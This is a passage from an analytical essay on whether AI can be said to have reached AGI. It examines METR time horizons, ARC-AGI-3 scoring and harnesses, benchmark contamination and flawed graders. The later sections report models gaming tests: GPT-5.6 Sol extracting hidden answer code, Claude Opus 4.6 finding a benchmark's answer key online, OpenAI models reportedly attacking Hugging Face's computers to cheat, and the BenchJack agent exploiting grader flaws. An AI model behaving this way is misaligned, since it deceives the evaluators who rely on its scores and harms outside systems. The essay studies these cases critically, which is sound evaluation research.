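*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gave Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. METR does not appear to have published those figures for Astra, and they probably belong to an older model. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

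METR's November 2026 update gives a much longer time horizon for Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours.

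An AI that completes half of the tasks that take a person a work week is very far from doing a week of dependable work. An employer would usually want reliability nearer 99%, but METR does not publish a time horizon for that level. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Readers can extend the fitted curve to 99% themselves, but they shouldn't trust the answer. At 99%, (t/h)ᵇ has to equal 1/99, so for GPT-5

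t = 137 minutes / 99^(1/0.815) ≈ 29 seconds

The same calculation with Huxiu's pair of figures gives about 19 seconds. A model with five times GPT-5's 50% horizon would therefore have a shorter 99% horizon. This is mathematically possible because its curve is flatter, but it would be strange for a better model. More likely, the curve is wrong this far from the data it was fitted to.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found direct evidence that the simple curve does not fit everywhere. He reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are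 tenfold increases.

### The far end of the scale

Measurements on long tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On its results page, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's limit could be anywhere from most of a day's work to more than a week's.

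Changing the tasks can change the result even if the model stays the same. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. Mistakes in the analysis can also affect the result. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated some recent models' horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%.

Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

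The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, which should improve measurement at the upper end. But the report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure", which is a reason not to treat "a work week" as a precise number. METR would need to hire many people for weeks at a time to measure the longer tasks as carefully as the short ones.

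The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR overestimates all its human times by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too long, but the rate of growth stays the same. The trend could still be wrong if the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those timed on the easier ones.

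### Real tasks inside OpenAI

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and they do not depend on past conversations or knowledge of a company's code. METR therefore compares the AI with a new employee or freelancer rather than with someone who already knows the project. The AI performed substantially worse when METR's researchers judged its work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

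In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed.

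OpenAI's records of delegated work suggest that AI agents often do not succeed alone. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once (Fortune, 2026). In November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Results also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

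If agents complete 46% of such tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is probably around two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The science writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates horizons for the same models from their general benchmark results, and his estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. His other figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

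Naam is right that a horizon on METR's tasks should not be applied to office work without adjustment. But the internal figures may understate agents' abilities. Researchers know their agents are improving, so they can give them harder problems, including some that nobody could solve. They may also step in because they have changed their minds about what they want, which would count against the agent's autonomy without showing any lack of skill. METR's fixed tasks avoid these problems but omit most of what makes real work messy. The right figure for a typical research job probably lies between the two, and nobody has yet measured human researchers on the same internal tasks.

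Developers also train models more on work that is easy to check. They let models attempt problems many times and reward success, which works best when software can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much.

METR's update included two tasks that depend more on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's staff may have unusually strict standards. Still, designing tests that colleagues find useful is an ordinary part of a researcher's job.

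### The rest of the job

Most tests begin after somebody has decided what needs doing. In many jobs, that decision is the hardest part. A manager might ask for "something on the Leeds contract by Thursday", and the employee has to work out whether she wants a paragraph or a full report.

Astra seems better than its predecessors at asking for information it needs. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a person changing careers wanted a website for their job search. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. This is a single example chosen by the developer, but it shows a problem with tests of autonomy that count every question as human help, because they would score the previous model higher.

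Employees also work with other people. They persuade a colleague to send overdue figures, notice that a client is unhappy, and learn whose promises to believe. A benchmark that consists of written instructions and a folder of files tests none of this. Even the Remote Labor Index excluded projects that needed regular contact with the client. Ng's test could include such contact, because its subject can make calls, but it lasts only a few days, which is too short to show whether colleagues would come to trust the AI.

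A job can also require responsibility, which is not entirely an ability. In many places, only a licensed engineer may approve the plans for a bridge. An AI might do every calculation correctly and still be unable to do the engineer's job, since it cannot hold a licence or answer for a collapse. Nilsson focuses on capability, so someone judging the AI can sensibly count any corrections the engineer makes before signing as help, but not the signature itself.

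Learning on the job is the largest omission from these tests. METR's comparison with a newly arrived freelancer in effect tests the first day of a job, but an employee in her third year knows which reports go unread and which machine breaks down in winter. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, partly substitutes for this learning by letting Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. Even so, an agent could score very well on separate tasks and still repeat a mistake that its manager corrected two months earlier. A fair test would leave one agent in the same job for three months and compare its errors in the first and last weeks with those of a new employee.

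### Evidence from employers

Companies have strong reasons to find out whether AI can do a job, but their decisions about using it depend on much more than ability. A hospital might not use a capable system because of the law, the cost of connecting it to old records, or doubts about who would pay for a mistake. So it makes sense that, under Nilsson's rule, a capability counts even if nobody uses it.

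Companies can also adopt AI before it is good enough. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. In 2024, the assistant would have passed a test based on the number of jobs it had taken over.

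Employment figures are even harder to interpret. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be hiring. It also cites research that found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both findings can be true, because a company can hire more people overall while recruiting fewer beginners.

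Employment can rise or fall at the same level of AI ability, so neither finding shows what AI can do without help. If one accountant with an AI can do the work of two, a firm may cut half its accountants even though the AI couldn't do either person's job alone. The same firm may instead hire more accountants if lower prices bring in more customers, even though the AI now does most of the work.

Records from individual workplaces would be more informative. If a company gave an AI all the duties of one position for a year, logged every correction staff made to its work, and kept the AI in the position afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the AI could do that job, especially if other companies got the same result. Such trials across a list of occupations fixed in advance would come close to the test Nilsson described in 2005.

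## Can a test use tasks no one can prepare for?

Employment tests mostly leave out learning on the job, but learning is the basis of the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rephrases as how quickly you can learn new skills.

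Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at any particular task by supplying enough training data or enough hand-written rules. The system can then have a ready response to almost everything the task involves and never have to work anything out. "You can always achieve skill by memorization," he told Fast Company in an interview that appears in QOSHE's *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026).

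Suppose two students both score 80% in a Latin exam, one after a month of lessons and the other after six years. The first student is the faster learner, but the scores don't show this. An examiner who did not know how long each had studied could compare how fast they learn by setting an exam in a language neither had seen before.

Chollet designed his tests to be that exam. He runs them through ARC Prize, a nonprofit he founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

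### Coloured grids

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker saw a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. Every puzzle had a different rule, and all of them required only ideas small children have, such as objects and counting. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. Scores rose little as language models grew larger, until OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did far better in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combined several rules. On that test o3 scored about 3% and the average person 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% (ARC Prize's *Results*).

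Keeping the test puzzles secret did not stop models from being trained on similar material. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any developer had deliberately trained a model for the test, or how much the exposure helped.

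Chollet had never claimed that passing the first test, ARC-AGI-1, showed much. In January 2025 he wrote that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt, but that passing it showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (reprinted in Willison, 2025).

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and were designed to work differently, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

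On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. AI models learn from their prompt that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

In a game called cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. This takes all four of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test:

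- **Exploration:** pressing keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling:** turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** guessing that the pattern in the corner is the target.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing the order of turns and dips, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens.

The designers kept letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They also checked whether two games were too alike. Two games probably shared too much if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Later levels in a game combine what players learned in earlier ones. A player who presses keys at random should almost never get past the easy first level.

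### Counting actions

To find out how people learn the games, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play them at a testing centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* report counts 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 participants. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game they played, with no instructions, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

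The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. For one level, the report gives the formula

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median among people who completed that level.

On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, an AI that also needs 20 scores 100%. If it needs 25, it scores (20/25)², or 64%, and if it needs 40, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. ARC Prize stops an AI that reaches five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so 4% is the lowest possible score for completing a level.

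Under the formula, an AI that finished in 10 actions would score 1.15², or 132%, although the report's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), a study that used the official scoring program, squares the ratio before applying the cap, which gives 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, each level's weight is its number, so the weights add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3 and gets stuck on level 4 scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for the game. Beating the baseline on those three levels would not raise that score. The final score is the average over all the games.

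This measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. His definition is about how much experience a learner needs, but the test counts actions only from the start of the game. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would, like the student with six years of Latin, start with experience that the score leaves out.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That spring, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 of their replays and reasoning records.

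The models often identified what a key did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus had found by its sixth move that it could turn the container and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

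Part of the problem was the harness. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

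OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The 38.3% is not comparable with the 7.8%, which came from the harder hidden games.

GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports the model's results on the hidden games under two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model had to choose which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" harness used OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before each move.

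| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it finished. But once a leading model understood the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept unusually compact notes, inventing a kind of algebra for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make next.

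Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit that Knoop had described at the launch (TBPN Digest, *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3*, 2026).

Google and Anthropic soon caught up. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on 10 November, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. Other companies' models still scored low. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at the grid puzzles and bad at the games, although a harness that suited Inkling better might have narrowed the gap.

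### The model or the whole system?

When ARC Prize launched the games, it excluded scores from specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it. An experiment supported this decision. Researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness seems to have helped only where its designers' ideas suited the game.

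OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no hints about any game. They let a model keep its reasoning from earlier moves, as every human tester could. A person who had to forget her reasoning after each move and rely on her notes would probably also do badly. The spring scores were therefore partly a false fail, but memory was not the only problem, because Opus 4.7 also formed wrong theories about the rules.

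The standard harness is still useful because it treats every company's model the same way and outsiders can read the notes that the model relies on. With the adapter, only OpenAI can read some of the model's memory. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. A fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

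TNW also notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Without reasoning, Astra had little private reasoning for the adapter to retain, so the adapter's better record of earlier moves may explain much of the gap.

The choice of harness affects which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the standard harness Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, more than Fable's best listed score. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result. This is better than choosing one, because a company that wants to use an agent needs to know what the whole system can do, while a researcher comparing models needs the conditions to be the same.

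Systems built specifically for the games can score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs a compressed open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of rules it has confirmed and ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, but the two were tested on different games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which won the contest, scored 72.56% on the fully private games.

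Such systems belong in a contest, but their success weakens the claim that nobody can prepare for the games. Developers cannot train on the hidden games, but they can study the format, build suitable tools and train on imitations. The *ARC-AGI-3* report identifies this danger and says the official leaderboard will try to discount such preparation. But ARC Prize cannot check what a company trained its model on, and every company had five months to study the public games before Astra came out.

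Some evidence suggests that the models' ability extends beyond this format. In July, OpenAI cited a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game explains its rules in words and is the sequel to a famous one, so it was more familiar than its release date suggests. A better check would be to give the current models a few dozen games in an unannounced format and publish the scores from the first day.

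### Which humans score 100%?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results at launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that at least two people had finished each game, though many readers must have concluded that an ordinary person could finish all of them.

Individual testers did much worse. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which only 145 (42%) completed every level. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI used the logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten points below that average and 62 points below the 100% human standard.

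The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed, because it is the median for people who completed a level. On a hard level, those may be the best two or three players out of ten. *momom2's Shortform*, written by a reader of the technical report, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted. It argues that the scoring guarantees people a high mark, punishes anything below human level and hides anything above it.

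The complaint about the top of the scale is right. An AI reaches the 115% cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so the score does not reflect that Astra needed only half as many actions as the baseline. But momom2 goes too far in calling the metric close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human, because an AI that takes a quarter more actions than the median finisher still gets 64% for the level. The criticism would have been fairer before April 2026, when ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median finisher and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, partly because one lucky human run could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize says the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

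The average tester's 48% may reflect low motivation as well as low ability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although testers had about 20. Some testers who gave up on an unfamiliar game when offered a $5 bonus might have finished it for $500.

Astra can fairly be compared with either the average tester or the panel, as long as the reader knows which is in use. The 100% figure comes from the panel and suits ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to learn anything that people can learn. But few individuals could reach it, just as few could pass exams in every profession. Astra beat the average tester even in the standard harness, scoring 62.7% on the harder hidden games, but it caught up with the panel only when it used the adapter.

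### Why a perfect score did not settle the question

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president spoke of having reached AGI, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a fixed goal, though the player has to find it. Most real problems are messier. Someone trying to improve a school, for example, has to decide what would count as an improvement and cannot start over.

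ARC Prize also said it had made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its launch announcement contains no such warning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from before the launch, said instead that people could declare the arrival of AGI once an artificial system matched the learning efficiency of humans. Astra did that by the test's only measure of learning efficiency.

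But ARC Prize had stated its stricter standard before it saw Astra's score. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. On the day of the launch, according to TBPN Digest, Knoop said that a fourth version was in progress, a fifth was planned, and the field could declare AGI when ARC Prize ran out of gaps to test. The technical report calls the gap between AI and people "a moving target". These statements meant that no single version could settle whether AGI had arrived, though the publicity for ARC-AGI-3 made this easy to miss.

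Chollet's standard is more useful than vaguer objections to claims of AGI because it requires a sceptic to produce a task that ordinary people can do and the AI cannot. It is harder to use for confirming that AGI has arrived, because ARC Prize's designers might fail to produce another such task only because they had run out of ideas or money. The standard also does not specify how many people must find a task easy, which matters after a test in which most attempts at the public games failed.

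ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The organisers accept that AI proved famous theorems in 2026, but describe this as working through problems that people had already formalised. ARC Prize is also considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

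Invention will be harder to score than a game. Counting actions works in a game because every level has a definite end that several people have reached, but nobody can say in advance how many steps a new idea should take. The designers will also have to choose tasks that ordinary people can do, unlike the prize-calibre tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

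## How can a system pass without the ability being tested?

ARC Prize kept its test games secret, but it could not stop companies from practising on similar games. Such practice can be a form of gaming, or raising a test result in a way that does not depend on the ability being tested. Deep Blue could play chess, so its results were not gamed in this sense.

Goodhart's law explains why gaming is so common. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A test score tracks ability as long as improving the ability is the easiest way to raise the score. When sales and prestige depend on the score, developers look for easier ways to raise it, and training pushes their models towards easier ways too.

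A system can pass a test without having the ability being tested, even if nobody intends it to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a program that researchers trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans. It learned to recognise which scans came from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places.

### Questions the system has seen

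Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Suppose a system solves 40% of problems that are new to it and 95% of those it has seen, and that it has seen 30% of the test. Its score is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 95% = 28% + 28.5% = 56.5%

A system that has seen none of the test and solves 50% of new problems would score 50%. It would rank below a system that solves fewer new problems but scores higher because it has already seen some of the test.

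A score of 56.5% could come from an uncontaminated system that solves 56.5% of new problems, or from one that solves only 18% of them but had seen half the test, so the score alone does not reveal contamination. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) argues that nobody can calculate afterwards how much contamination inflated a score, because training data are neither public nor fixed.

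An evaluator can write new problems to measure directly how well a system solves ones it has not seen. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. The main difficulty is making sure that the new problems are no harder than the old ones.

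The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI introduced in 2024. Each comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

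One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could give hints, so the test shows that the models remembered some problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

The other reason was bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the full set. The most common flaw was that the tests required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

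Such flaws lower the scores of models that don't remember the original repair, and combined with contamination they favour models that do. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better recall of material from training.

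OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that is right, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so about ten points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass those by luck, from memory, or because some of the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

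An agent can also look up answers during the test. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench partly by copying fixes from the project's own records. About a quarter of its correct answers were copied this way. Excluding them lowers its score to about 61%, though it might have solved some of those problems without copying.

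In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the answer key. It tried this 18 times and succeeded twice. In July, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Evaluators can look for repairs that match the original fix word for word, and for lower scores on problems written after the model's training ended. Cutting off internet access prevents most searches, but it also makes the test less like ordinary work, since programmers often look things up.

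### Practice on close copies

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Gemini's familiarity with ARC-AGI's colour code was a sign that it had been trained on such questions.

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In a controlled experiment in 2025, a team led by researchers at the AI company Cohere trained versions of one small model on different amounts of conversation from the site. As the share of these conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

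Whether practice counts as gaming depends on what the test is for. A model that gets better at programming by solving many programming problems has learned to program, but the same training undermines a test of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The usual sign of gaming is that scores improve on one test but not on other tests of the same ability. Evaluators can guard against gaming by changing the test's format without notice, but then they can't compare new scores with old ones.

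### Graders that can be fooled

Software scores most agent benchmarks, and it can make mistakes that a person would notice at once. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they checked results and seven had flaws in their tasks.

In the simplest case, an agent passed some τ-bench tasks by returning empty answers. In these tasks, an airline customer asks for something deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, so the right outcome is that the booking stays as it was. The agent scored 38% overall, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, used too narrow a range of inputs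 and so overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues automated the search for such faults. Their system, BenchJack, directs an AI agent to study a benchmark and find a way to score highly without doing the tasks. It has to start the benchmark the official way and can only use information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run. Without solving a single task, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks it attacked, and found 219 separate flaws.

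Many of the flaws came from poor separation between the agent and the grader. If both run on the same computer, the agent may be able to change the results or find the answers. Other benchmarks used an AI judge that could be swayed by clever wording, or gave credit to answers for containing the right keywords.

These results show what a model could have done, but not that any published score came about this way. Many of the faults can be fixed. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks open to such tricks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, had no known exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds, though a different attacker might still find some.

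### Models that cheat unprompted

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The name comes from training, when developers reward a model for high scores. If a trick earns the reward, training makes the model more likely to use tricks again.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can distort a result. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

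| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each method assumes something about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. METR normally counts the runs as failures, which assumes that the model would have failed every time. That is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

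Cheating seems to be more common on hard tasks. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. Rogero reports that METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test.

The rate also depends on how carefully someone looks for cheating. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the models passed 41.5% of the time under ordinary instructions, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the rate of honest solutions was 26.1%. Despite the title, one model did not cheat under those instructions.

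Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the records it examined, and another team found it in 3.4% of the records of successful runs. Part of the difference comes from which runs each audit counted, since a failed run gives less reason to suspect cheating. Different models and definitions of cheating probably matter too.

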